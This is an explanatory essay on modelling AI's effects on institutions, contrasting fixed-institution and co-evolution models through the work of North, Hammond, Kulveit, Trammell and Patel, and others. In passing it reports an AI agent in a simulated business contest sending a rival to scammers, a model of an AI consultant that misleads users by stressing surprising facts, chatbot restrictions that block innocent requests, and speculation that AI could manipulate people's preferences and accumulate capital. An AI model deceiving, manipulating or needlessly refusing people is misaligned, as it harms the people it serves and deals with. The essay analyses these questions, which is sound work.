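# Modelling AI as a tool added to fixed institutions or as changing together with them

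## What the two pictures say, and who holds them

Claims about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect a society depend on what the analyst assumes about its institutions, such as property law, firms, the civil service and elections. Some analysts use a fixed-institution model, in which AI changes but the institutions around it keep their present form. In a co-evolution model, AI changes institutions, and the changed institutions then alter which AI systems companies build and how people use them. Much of the vocabulary comes from economists and sociologists, who faced the same choice when they studied earlier machines.

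In *Before the flood*, an essay published on 6 December in his newsletter *Second Best*, the economist Samuel Hammond (2022) argued that people who study AI safety (the prevention of harm from AI systems) and people who study the future of work tend to commit a "horseless carriage" fallacy. They assume that a new technology "will change one big thing but leave everything else the same". The car replaced the carriage and put horses out of work, but it also changed everything around it, including institutions.

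Many of Hammond's examples come from American government. Agencies make regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which Hammond says obliges them to read and answer each public comment on a proposed rule. They can manage this while each comment takes somebody an afternoon to write, but Hammond expected AI to produce millions of them, all cogent and all different. A fixed-institution model covers the drop in the effort needed to write a comment. It leaves out whether the agency stops functioning, uses AI to do the reading, or persuades Congress to amend the act, which is most of what a citizen would want to know.

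He repeated the charge the following August in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. He compared AI safety with the "internet safety" of the early 2000s. That field dealt with identity theft, cybercrime and child exploitation, while the internet's larger effects were on politics and culture.

Later writers partly support his charge. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, complain that safety research concentrates on harmful content, manipulation and threats to cyber- and biosecurity, and neglects people's livelihoods. Sergey Parinov, an economist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, finds that most studies of generative AI's economic impact deal with the automation of work and its effects on jobs, wages and productivity, and he turns instead to the rules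 that coordinate economic activity. Both complaints introduce the writers' own proposals, so they are weaker evidence than a systematic survey of the literature would be. The charge is also less accurate now, since Hazra and colleagues themselves write about safety and work, and they examine structural change in labour markets as well as the jobs a machine might take.

### Rules, players, and the car

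Most of this debate relies on the economic historian Douglass North's definition of institutions. His Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), defines them as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". They consist of formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the way people enforce both. North's *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* gives a shorter definition, "the rules of the game in a society". For North, the players are organisations, which include political parties, regulators, companies, trade unions, churches and universities.

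The word "firm" can mean either an organisation or an institution. A particular company is an organisation, while the rules that make companies possible (limited liability, the employment contract, a manager's authority over staff) form an institution. The distinction matters for evidence about AI because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system changes as an organisation even if the licensing rules on who may sign a diagnosis stay the same. A survey that counts how many hospitals have bought such systems will not show whether those rules have changed.

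Rules also change at different speeds. In *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics to an Understanding of the Transition Problem*, a lecture for the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, North said that formal rules can change overnight, while informal constraints change very slowly. For example, a legislature can vote in an afternoon to permit AI-written court filings, but judges' habit of distrusting them could last a generation.

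A quantity is exogenous when the modeller sets it from outside the model, and endogenous when the model determines it. In the example of the car and the city, if a clerk lives five miles from the office (all the numbers here are invented), a horse-drawn tram at six miles an hour takes 50 minutes to get there, and a car at 30 miles an hour takes 10. If the city is exogenous, the car saves the clerk 40 minutes each way and there is nothing more to calculate.

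If the city is endogenous, it changes in response to the car. The clerk moves to a bigger house 20 miles out, the drive takes 40 minutes, and the saving shrinks to 10. Shops follow their customers, the council rewrites its planning rules to require parking, and the tram company loses its passengers and closes. People who never wanted a car now need one, and manufacturers design for the long suburban commute. The word "co-evolution" adds this last step, in which the altered city changes the car. The original estimate of a 40-minute saving was good for the first month, but it is a poor guide to the thirtieth year and leaves out the suburb.

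### Four positions

Few people defend the prediction that institutions will stay fixed, but a great many assume it as a method, for a decent reason. An economist who lets the technology, the law, the firm and the market all change at once cannot tell which of them produced the result, so she changes one and holds the others fixed. North thought that his profession had mistaken this method for a description of the world. He argued that neoclassical theory modelled a static economy without friction and assumed that neither institutions nor time matter. (Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, makes a related complaint about economists today.) North also said that one could safely ignore institutions only if striking and enforcing a bargain cost nothing. He and John Wallis had estimated that 45 percent of American national product in 1970 went to the sector that does this work.

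William Ogburn, an American sociologist who introduced the term "cultural lag" in 1922, thought that institutions do change, but late. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, his theory holds that inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, because each new element of a culture can combine with all the existing ones. The parts of a culture are connected, so a change in one calls for changes in others. In modern times, technology usually changes first and institutions follow, and the lag is the period of disequilibrium between the two changes. Ogburn's main test of the theory was compensation for accidents at work. According to Simply Psychology's *Cultural Lag*, industrial machinery injured workers for decades before compensation law caught up.

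The idea that institutions lag behind technology is still current. Writers at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, list the gap between fast technology and slow law among their reasons for expecting AI to disrupt institutions. Hammond at least sometimes holds this view too. In *AI and Leviathan*, he describes a technological base that shifts faster than the institutions above it can follow.

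Sociologists have been more critical of cultural lag. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's history, it was popular from the 1920s through the 1950s and survived sound criticism that it was subjective. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* records two further objections: cultural change sometimes comes before technical change, and a part of society that no longer fits the rest is not necessarily "behind", because catching up may not be its proper course.

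The objection about catching up seems to me the more damaging, because a lag is a delay in reaching some end state, and the theory has to specify that state.

The internet helped to topple governments in the Arab Spring, as Hammond recounts in his series, while China's rulers watched the same revolts and redoubled their spending on surveillance. Institutions responded to the same technology in opposite ways, and no measure of delay would have predicted each country's response. The Lawfare writers expect AI to widen such differences between countries.

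In its extreme form, the lag theory becomes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society takes whatever form the technology requires. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that AI damages the rule of law, universities and a free press. They stop short of determinism, however, because they also credit institutions with a capacity to evolve and adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject determinism outright, especially the notion that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

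North's work supports the reverse view, that institutions come first and technology follows. As Austen and O'Connell (2015) explain in *Nobel Laureate Douglass North's work leaves a strong legacy for economics*, he held that institutions matter more than technology for economic performance. North argued that rules that reward piracy will produce pirate organisations, and rules that reward production will produce firms. Likewise, the expected pay-off governs what people learn, while competition governs how fast they learn it. In the age of exploration, a large prize for finding longitude at sea drew effort into making accurate clocks, while in medieval Europe the returns may have lain in military technology. On this view, the AI a country gets depends on what its liability law, copyright law and public budgets reward.

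In the pure version of that argument, technology is passive, and there is evidence against so strong a claim. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, whose study Hammond cites, looked at the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so the economists could compare those places. Where politicians became able to monitor distant officials, the bureaucracy grew, and small offices that ran on personal trust gave way to something more like a modern state. North himself did not hold the pure version, since he thought institutions and technology together determine the costs of production.

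The remaining position is that each changes the other. Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls the co-evolution of civilisation with science and technology the central problem of this century. The education researcher Steve Watson gives a small example in the University of Cambridge's *Don't worry about Generative AI. It's just part of our cyborg-like future*. Users wanted chatbots that could make images, and developers supplied them. Deepfakes followed, so developers added restrictions. These blocked some innocent requests, which Watson expects to prompt another round of changes.

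In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society balance each other. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could push a country out of this corridor in either direction. The state might gain overwhelming powers of surveillance, or it might lose its legitimacy to private actors whom AGI has strengthened.

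A claim of co-evolution needs evidence that technology changes institutions and that institutions change technology, but much writing on AI and society offers evidence of only one. China is again an example of both. The internet prompted the state to strengthen its controls, and the changed state then began to shape AI. By 2023, Hammond reports, Chinese regulators had drafted rules that would require security reviews for ChatGPT-like models and forbid output that subverts state power. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) also reject the one-way account, criticising writers who expect AGI simply to dissolve human institutions.

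### Tool or agent is a separate question

Arguments about institutions often get mixed up with an argument about whether AI is an agent or a tool. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it might take power from people. Margaryan (2025) replies in *AI is not an agent* that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on its own conduct, which present machines cannot do.

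Economists use "agent" in a weaker sense. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) counts an AI system as an agent if it has information, a range of possible outputs, and behaviour that looks as though it served some preference. For this purpose, the system only needs to appear to reason. Margaryan's view of minds and the economists' models could therefore both be right.

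Neither answer settles whether institutions will change. The printing press was clearly a tool, yet it led to civil wars and drove the consolidation of the nation-state, as a later part of *AI and Leviathan* points out. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article on Farrell's website, likewise sets superintelligent agents aside and still expects large models to have profound effects on society. The two questions therefore allow four combinations of answers.

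| | Institutions fixed | Institutions changing |
|---|---|---|
| **AI as a tool** | Immorlica and colleagues, in their example of a cost-cutting technology | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| **AI as an agent** | Immorlica and colleagues, in their main model (thinly held) | Hadfield and Koh; Harré |

Immorlica and colleagues appear twice because they treat holding institutions fixed as a modelling choice. They report that economists have usually treated AI as a technology that lowers costs or improves information. Their own example of this approach is a game about email in which the new technology can leave its users worse off.

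Their main model keeps the existing game and gives each player an AI consultant. In the game, each player chooses an action and receives a payoff u(a, ω), where a is everyone's actions and ω is the state of the world. The player and the consultant exchange messages, recorded as a transcript τ, at a cost c(τ), which leaves the player with u(a, ω) − c(τ). The consultant's payoff, v(τ, ω), depends on the conversation and the state of the world but not on the player's payoff. A consultant rewarded for seeming helpful at the time may therefore stress an option's surprising features over its representative ones. In one numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from such a consultant, although everything it tells her is true.

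The players' options, their payoffs from the game and the order of play all stay the same, so North's rules of the game are literally fixed here. But the authors then ask how platforms and markets should adapt once everyone has such a consultant, and that question falls outside the cell. It is hard to find a serious text that predicts a society full of artificial agents but otherwise just like the present one.

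Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research handbook, consider how AI agents could change institutions. Economists have long explained the limits on a firm's size by the difficulty of coordinating people, who communicate slowly and may shirk. AI agents might do neither, so firms could grow much larger. Hadfield and Koh ask what new institutions such an economy would require, and add that market forces will drive the design of the agents, so the economy will shape the agents as well. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, takes a similar approach using evolutionary theory, and treats firms as computational processes under selection at several levels at once.

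Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool but still expect it to change a great deal. They consider it a "normal" technology, as they do electricity and the internet. They expect the transformation to take decades because adoption is slow, and they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI systems.

Whether analysts model institutions as fixed or changing affects their forecasts of how large an economic gain AI will bring, how soon social change will follow a technical advance, and how long present trends in AI capabilities will continue. It also affects whether they can conclude from testing a single AI system that its use will serve people well, and whether they should expect a regulator to be able to write a rule once or to need to revise it as companies respond.

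## Deciding what a model may hold fixed

Every model of AI and society holds some institutions fixed. To decide which, an analyst can list those her conclusion relies on and estimate both the usual and the fastest plausible rate at which each could change. She then compares those rates with the length of the forecast period. Finally, she marks the assumptions that would reverse the conclusion if wrong, because an error that changes the answer by a few percent does much less harm.

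Suppose a justice ministry wants to know how many court interpreters it will need once AI translates speech well. The answer depends on a statute that requires a certified human at criminal trials, on the interpreters' pay scale, and on judges' willingness to trust a machine. Parliament could amend the statute within two years, the ministry renegotiates pay every spring, and the judges' attitudes might last a generation. The ministry can treat the statute as fixed for next year's budget, but a thirty-year forecast must allow for its amendment, because demand for interpreters may collapse without it. The pay scale changes soonest, but a mistake about it would only make the budget somewhat wrong.

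### Comparing the speeds

Two equations make the comparison more exact. Let A be the level of AI, on whatever measure suits the forecast, and let R be the state of one institution, such as the share of hearings in which courts accept machine translation.

dA/dt = g(R) · A

dR/dt = [R*(A) − R] / τ

In the first equation, AI grows at a rate g that depends on the institution, because courts that accept machine translation give developers a reason to improve it. In the second, the institution moves towards R*(A), the state that would suit the present level of AI. The larger the adjustment time τ (tau), the slower it moves.

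If τ is much longer than the forecast period, R usually changes little and the analyst can use today's value throughout, which gives a fixed-institution model. If τ is much shorter than the time AI takes to change appreciably, R stays close to R*(A), and she can treat the institution as already adjusted. She then replaces R with R*(A) in the first equation and solves only that equation, although the institution still affects the result. When AI and the institution change at comparable speeds, she has to solve both equations together.

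To see how far a slow institution trails, suppose that AI doubles every four months whatever the courts do, and that the suitable state of the institution rises in proportion to AI (these numbers are invented too). The growth rate g is then about 0.17 a month. Under the second equation, R keeps rising but never catches up, and it settles at a fraction 1/(1 + gτ) of the suitable level. That fraction is 85 percent for an institution with an adjustment time of one month, 32 percent for 12 months and 19 percent for 24 months.

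Many rules change in steps, which makes it easier to calculate how much AI changes between revisions. If a regulator ties a rule to a measure of AI that doubles every four months, and revising the rule takes 24 months, the measure doubles six times and grows 64-fold before the revision. If revising the rule takes 12 months, the measure doubles three times and grows 8-fold. Halving the delay therefore reduces the growth factor to its square root. Slower AI progress, with the measure doubling every eight months, would also reduce growth over 24 months to 8-fold. How much 64-fold growth matters depends on the measure, because a system with 64 times the computing power need not be 64 times as dangerous.

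The equations use an average speed of change, which is misleading for institutions that last for a century and then fall in a week. For these, the analyst needs the chance of a break during the forecast period. A risk of 1 percent a year is small in a two-year forecast but comes to about 26 percent over thirty years. The equations also assume that there is a suitable state R*(A) to move towards, a weakness critics found in Ogburn's theory of cultural lag. Where countries could respond to the same technology in opposite ways, the analyst needs a separate R* for each response, or a model of the politics that chooses between them.

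### Assumptions that economists rarely list

An analyst can compare speeds only for the institutions she has thought to list. In "Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens", an essay from February 2026, Jan Kulveit argues that economists writing about the world after AGI tend to leave out the most important ones, letting the numbers in their models change but keeping the structure fixed. He describes economic modelling as reducing a very complicated world to something like ten numbers and a few differential equations. He thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to keep. An economist with different intuitions could often have found different equations that led to different conclusions.

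One of the six assumptions Kulveit discusses is that preferences are stable, which lets economists predict what people will buy and count a purchase as a gain to the buyer. He compares an adult dealing with a far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with her parents, who can change what she wants, sometimes by manipulation but often by explaining consequences or showing her something new. If AI could do this to adults, a purchase would no longer be good evidence that the buyer was better off. He thinks people might need so much legal protection from such influence that economists could no longer start from liberal or libertarian premises. One of his readers partly agreed, but pointed out that societies already restrict addictive products and stay liberal on the whole.

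Economists also take enforced property rights as given, and use them to work out who receives the income from land, machines and shares. Kulveit writes that, in practice, owning something often means that a state or a company keeps a row about it in a database. The row has value because the state can monitor people, has a monopoly on force, and is willing to enforce rights independently. AI could affect all three conditions, so a forecast of who will own what is also partly a forecast about political power.

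Firm boundaries determine the model's units, which are the companies that hire, invest and set prices. Kulveit uses Coase's explanation of why firms exist to argue that AI may cut the costs of both trading in markets and managing a large organisation, so firms could grow or shrink. A reader doubted that trading would get cheaper, because AI also makes fraud easier. He cited a simulated contest between AI agents running vending businesses. When a rival asked for good suppliers, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 gave it the contact details of scammers.

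To model competition, an economist has to count the competitors. Users can copy an AI system, split it into versions or merge it with another, and it is unclear whether a thousand copies of one system are a thousand sellers or one. AI is also hard to classify as capital or labour. People own capital and can accumulate it, while nobody can own labour and its quantity changes slowly. A tractor is capital and a farmer is labour, but an AI system might be mass-produced like a tractor and also learn and make decisions like a farmer. Kulveit notes that the distinction was already unclear in slave economies.

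The last assumption is that only humans consume. Economists treat production as a means to human consumption, and profits matter because owners eventually spend them. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on goals of their own, output could rise while people consumed less.

The list matters most for the economies Kulveit had in mind, where AI is more capable than people. Few of its assumptions are likely to fail soon enough to upset a forecast of next year's office productivity. The list also omits market power, which another reader suggested adding because most models assume near-perfect competition, and AI may concentrate markets more than earlier technologies did, especially in hardware.

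### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Kulveit's most detailed case is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists often use it to argue that people will still have work after AI has overtaken them. In an invented example, an AI system can draft 20 contracts or 100 letters in an hour, and a clerk can draft one contract or ten letters. To draft a letter, the AI system gives up a fifth of a contract, while the clerk gives up only a tenth. If they trade at 0.15 contracts a letter, the clerk gets 1.5 contracts for an hour's letters, instead of the one she could have drafted herself. The AI system's owner gives up 0.15 contracts for each letter instead of 0.2, so both gain and the clerk has a job.

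This works because the AI system's time is scarce, so an hour it spends on letters is an hour it can't spend on contracts. But if the owner can start a second copy for 50 cents' worth of computing, that copy writes 100 letters in an hour at half a cent each, and nobody will pay the clerk more than five cents for the ten she writes in that time. She still has a comparative advantage in letters, and the principle still holds. Kulveit's own example, a wage 10,000 times below the legal minimum, is equally consistent with it.

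At such wages, small frictions are enough to end the trade. If the employer spends more than five cents on instructing the clerk and checking her letters, he will not hire her at all. Kulveit compares this to the position of five-year-olds, whom a modern economy does not employ. (A reader pointed out that some of them work as models and child actors, and thought that adults might likewise find work that consists of being human, such as sitting for artists.)

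But copies need chips and electricity, and his argument is weaker while these are scarce. If the computing for one hour could earn $50 elsewhere, each letter costs the owner 50 cents in lost earnings, and the clerk's hour is worth up to $5. Comparative advantage can therefore support wages as long as demand for computing exceeds supply. An economist who relies on this effect should compare the forecast period with the time needed to build chip factories and data centres.

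### What ten doubtful assumptions leave

Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, each of which could flip the result. If the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right, he writes, the analysis holds in only 0.6 percent of worlds. That figure is 0.6 to the tenth power, which assumes the ten views are independent. They probably aren't, and if they were either all right or all wrong, the analysis would hold in 60 percent of worlds.

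An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the world is equally likely to stay fairly normal or to become strange, and each assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding if it stays normal and a 30 percent chance if it becomes strange. (These figures are again invented.) Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 17 percent. Assumptions can also make each other less likely. Kulveit complains that some economists treat AI as capital that anyone can buy and replicate, and also rely on comparative advantage to keep human labour relevant. The second assumption is least safe where the first is true, and if assumptions conflict badly enough, the chance that all ten hold drops to zero. If we don't know how the assumptions are related, we can say only that this chance is between 0 and 60 percent.

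The calculation also requires that the failure of any one assumption would reverse the conclusion. If only three of the ten could do so, and those three are independent, the figure rises to about 22 percent. And if each failure flips a yes-or-no result, two failures flip it back, so the conclusion would be right about half the time, though for the wrong reasons. The 0.6 percent is therefore the chance that the reasoning is sound throughout, not the chance that the conclusion is true.

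One commenter on the essay agreed that economists can write down rigorous but misguided models, but was disappointed that Kulveit gave no clear example of a model whose conclusion fails. Predictions of explosive growth, or of a shrinking labour share of income, seemed to him to hold even when some AI systems are consumers. Another reader replied that comparative advantage was such an example, though Kulveit could have made its implications more explicit.

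Kulveit replied that a footnote named two texts, Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's economic effect and an essay on capital that Philip Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had not wanted to focus on individual papers, and he referred readers to critiques of both that he had obtained from Claude Opus 4.6. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell, but did not explain in the reply how he reached these numbers. Even if they are right, they do not answer the objection, because a conclusion can still hold when an assumption fails, and one has to go through the particular text to find out whether it does.

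### Trammell and Patel on inherited capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines need people to run them, each extra machine adds less than the one before, just as a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. If the stock of capital doubles and the return on it falls by more than half, capital owners as a group earn less, and wages rise. Once robots can do without workers, the return no longer falls so quickly, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

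Their figures use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they calculate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. After full automation, they expect the coefficient for income to reach about 0.95, even if everyone then saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich continue saving more and earning higher returns, inequality keeps growing beyond 0.95.

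Trammell and Patel's argument covers a period long enough for almost any institution to change. They do not predict when AGI will arrive, but they cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for the automation of all work is just after 2100, and the inheritance they describe then takes generations. The table applies the procedure to their argument, and the speeds in it are rough judgements.

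| Assumption | How fast it could change | What happens to the conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace workers in nearly everything people buy | This is the condition the essay starts from | Reversed, if people keep spending heavily on human work |
| States enforce private property | Slowly in peacetime, overnight in a revolution | Reversed, or replaced by a contest for power |
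| People own the capital | Unknown, for lack of any precedent | Wealth may still concentrate, but heirs do not get it |
| Some people keep saving more than others | Over generations | Weakened: inequality is very high but may level off |
| Large investors earn higher returns | Over years, with financial regulation and technology | Weakened: the gap widens more slowly |
| Governments do not tax capital heavily | Over years, if countries cooperate | Reversed, as Trammell and Patel themselves argue |

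The best defence of the essay by Trammell and Patel is that they state their condition: they explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's model and believes that AI will bring about growth driven by capital. Kulveit accepts this kind of narrow analysis if the writer carefully marks where it applies. He objects to presenting it as a general forecast, and the qualifications were partly lost here. In the essay's subtitle, Trammell and Patel call Piketty "probably right about the future". In a note sharing the essay, Patel wrote that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, and he did not mention Piketty's model as a condition.

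Trammell and Patel also let more institutions change than Kulveit's criticism suggests. They expect family trusts to become better at stopping heirs from spending, and more companies to stay in private hands. They work out how automation would weaken the power to tax. Suppose a country raises its tax on capital and an investor sends all new investment abroad. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100 percent, this takes a year. Trammell and Patel also ask why anyone would keep private property in an automated economy, and answer that its main purpose would be to spread power. Otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds.

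Trammell and Patel also argue that democracy could survive. Some scholars hold that workers won the vote because industry needed them, and that they could lose it when industry no longer does. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which may remain widespread. They think people could, with some imagination, design a system in which everyone keeps enough of this power to demand a say. They compare this to how people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit.

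In a comment under the essay, Kulveit answers that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, they would also give the state a reason to want fewer people at large. He adds that human control of the state depends on soldiers and officials being human and on the possibility of revolt, and that both would weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income falls. The system Trammell and Patel hope for would have to withstand this, but they do not describe it in detail.

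His point about ownership is a stronger objection. He expects AI systems to end up owning most capital, because fast change creates new kinds of asset and the AI systems will know more about them than human investors do. Trammell and Patel treat the entrepreneurs of the future as capital that families own and pass down, and they offer no argument that this will last. Their conclusion about heirs therefore depends on family ownership staying fixed for a century or more, though their conclusion that labour's share will fall does not.

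Other critics accept the institutions and question the economics. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht points out that, on most estimates, firms cannot easily substitute capital for labour, though he finds it plausible that AI will change this. In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell concedes that the usual argument for a collapse in labour's share is "too quick". Some goods are "human-intrinsic", which means people want a human to supply them, and spending on these goods could keep labour's share up. This concession bears on the first row of the table, which an analyst looking only for institutional assumptions would have missed because it describes a fact about technology and taste. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that people in these debates often do not realise which assumptions they are making.

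### Models in which the rules change

If the comparison of speeds shows that an analyst must model an institution, she will find few formal models to copy. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, surveyed economic world models, which are simulations in which households, firms and banks interact and produce prices and employment as a result. They write the rules of the economy at time t as I(t) and add an equation for how the rules change:

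I(t+1) = Φ(I(t), x(t+1), beliefs, actions and circumstances of the agents)

Here x stands for the state of the whole economy, including prices and employment, and Φ (phi) is the process by which rules change. The survey sorts models into six levels. From Level 1 to Level 4, the simulated agents progress from fixed routines to language models that acquire new skills, but Φ is switched off, so the rules stay as the modeller wrote them. Level 5 switches Φ on, so contracts, market rules or policies respond to what the agents do. At Level 6, the modeller also keeps correcting the simulation against new data from the real economy.

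Han and colleagues accepted 737 of 7,836 candidate papers as economic world models, most of them at the lower levels. Level 4 was uncommon, Level 5 rarer still, and Level 6 almost absent. Language models did most of the sorting and the researchers checked doubtful cases, so the exact count is open to question, but the pattern is clear. Business and economics journals, where one might expect the most interest in institutions, published almost nothing above Level 2.

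Even a Level 5 modeller holds something fixed, because she has to write Φ. For example, the voting procedure may stay the same in a simulated parliament that can change the tax code. She has replaced an assumption about rules with one about how rules change. This is often an improvement, but people usually know less about how rules change than about the rules themselves.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, take another approach and borrow from evolutionary biology. Their AI systems reproduce when people or the systems themselves pay for more copies. Lo and Zhao call a system aligned when it spends some of its resources on a service to people, which slows its own reproduction. From time to time, a failure hits every copy of a system at once, and people may choose to restore the copies that helped them. Being helpful then works as a kind of insurance.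 When people reward helpfulness only by restoring systems, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation of AI, c is the cost of helping, and s is how accurately people restore the helpful copies, which has to be above one half. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the systems' ability to restore themselves with people's ability to restore them. If failures have a probability of 5 percent, helping costs 10 percent of resources, people never make a mistake and the systems cannot restore themselves, the share is one half. If the systems have a fifth of the human capacity for repair, it drops to 0.31.

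AI helpfulness and human population growth affect each other. More helpful AI lets the human population grow, a larger population can restore more systems, and AI then gains more from helping. The same loop can also drive both helpfulness and population down. One set of 1,000 simulations used the same parameters and starting point and varied only when failures occurred. In 52 percent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth.

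Lo and Zhao use the shortcut for fast adjustment in much of their analysis, treating AI behaviour as if it had already settled (a "time-scale approximation"). Their appendix shows that this can fit badly. They simulate what happens after people stop controlling which systems may reproduce, with 50 generations of AI to each human generation. In the three cases they try, helpful behaviour eventually settles at 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, but its average during the first human generation is still at least 0.87. The median time to come close to the final value is between 12 and 45 human generations, which is 300 years or more, so the assumption that behaviour has already settled would be wrong for the lifetime of everyone now alive.

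Lo and Zhao's model leaves out institutions such as parliaments, courts and companies. It reduces what people do to a few quantities, such as the accuracy of their rewards, and they acknowledge that real responses may depend on more complex institutions. Even so, the basic version needs eleven numbers and a curve for how strongly AI affects population growth. They say the main ones are hard to estimate. When they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, AI was helpful enough for human survival in 2.4 percent of them. When they made four of the ranges more favourable, the figure was 99.7 percent. They present their results as theoretical conditions and warn against using them as forecasts.

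A model that institutional economists would find realistic would need far more coefficients. Ten institutions that can each affect the other nine require 90, even without AI, and there are too few comparable historical cases to estimate them. This is why critics object that a co-evolution model can fit anything. With enough adjustable numbers, a modeller could reproduce the opposite of what happened as easily as what did happen.

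Harré's evolutionary account of firms shows the problem in its purest form. He uses the Price equation, which divides the change in average performance into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition within them:

w̄ Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)]

Here π is performance, w is success in surviving and spreading, g labels a group such as a firm, and i labels a member of it. Harré chose this form because it uses only covariances and assumes nothing about causes. For the same reason, the equation cannot make forecasts. It splits a change that has already happened into parts, and it would split the opposite change equally well. A forecaster must add a claim about what will make some firms spread, and only that claim can be false.

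The objection also applies to fixed-institution models. If Kulveit is right that economists can usually find equations to match their intuitions, then in these models they do it earlier, when they choose their assumptions. But a model with three adjustable numbers is easier to prove wrong than one with ninety, which is a good reason to hold an institution fixed whenever the comparison of speeds allows it.

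Han and colleagues warn that agents and rules can evolve together in a way that is coherent inside a simulation but unlike any real economy, and they want modellers to keep correcting against observations. This helps, but a simulation that a modeller corrects every day will always look accurate, so she should record and score each forecast before making the correction. She should also score a forecast for the same date that assumes fixed institutions. The justice ministry could do this with its interpreters by writing down now when it expects parliament to amend the statute, how many interpreters it expects the courts to employ two years after that, and how many it expects them to employ on the same date if the statute stays as it is.

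## Tracing how AI and institutions change each other

A modeller who lets the rules of an economy change has to say what changes them. It isn't enough to say that AI and the courts co-evolve, because that gives no cause and is compatible with any outcome. In Part III of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines a specific sequence of events for the early 2030s. AI makes lawsuits easier to bring, so more people sue. The courts can't keep up and start to sort disputes by type. More businesses then take their disputes to private arbitration, where AI judges can review the evidence in an afternoon.

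A researcher could check these steps by counting lawsuits and arbitrations and measuring waiting times. But the steps only describe how AI changes the courts. To show co-evolution, Hammond would have to add that demand from arbitration changed which AI systems companies built.

### The costs of bargaining and monitoring

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people as well as economists supposed. He answered that using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price and check the work. An employer who gives orders to staff avoids some of these steps. Managing staff also costs money, so a firm grows until one more task would cost as much to organise inside it as to buy from outside.

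Suppose a publisher needs an index for a book (the figures are invented). A freelancer charges $400, and finding her and checking her work costs another $150, for a total of $550. An employee's time costs $450 and supervision $60, for a total of $510, so the publisher keeps the job in-house. If AI cuts the cost of finding and checking freelancers to $30 and the cost of supervision to $20, the freelancer costs $430 and the employee $470, so the publisher hires the freelancer. If AI cut only the cost of supervision, the job would stay in-house. A forecaster who expects AI to lower transaction costs therefore has to say which ones, and by how much, before predicting whether firms will grow or shrink.

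Hammond extends Coase's argument to the state in Part II. In principle, factories and their neighbours could trade property rights over the air, but it is cheaper for a government to tax pollution according to a rough estimate of the harm. Shared time zones and units of measurement also reduce the need for bargaining. If AI changes these costs, he expects the size and scope of government to change too. Firms that outsource the wrong things lose money, and then close or reorganise. Governments face pressure to change from bondholders, mobile capital and workers, and occasionally revolutionaries, but Hammond concedes that this pressure is weaker and less direct. A state could therefore keep an inefficient form for a long time, so the theory is a poor guide to when governments will change.

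Hammond's main modern example is the taxi. A passenger at the kerb can't tell whether a driver is safe or a fare is fair, so cities licensed taxis. Smartphones then connected riders with drivers directly, and ratings and tracking replaced much of the checking done through licensing. By his figures, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He concludes that governance of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms.

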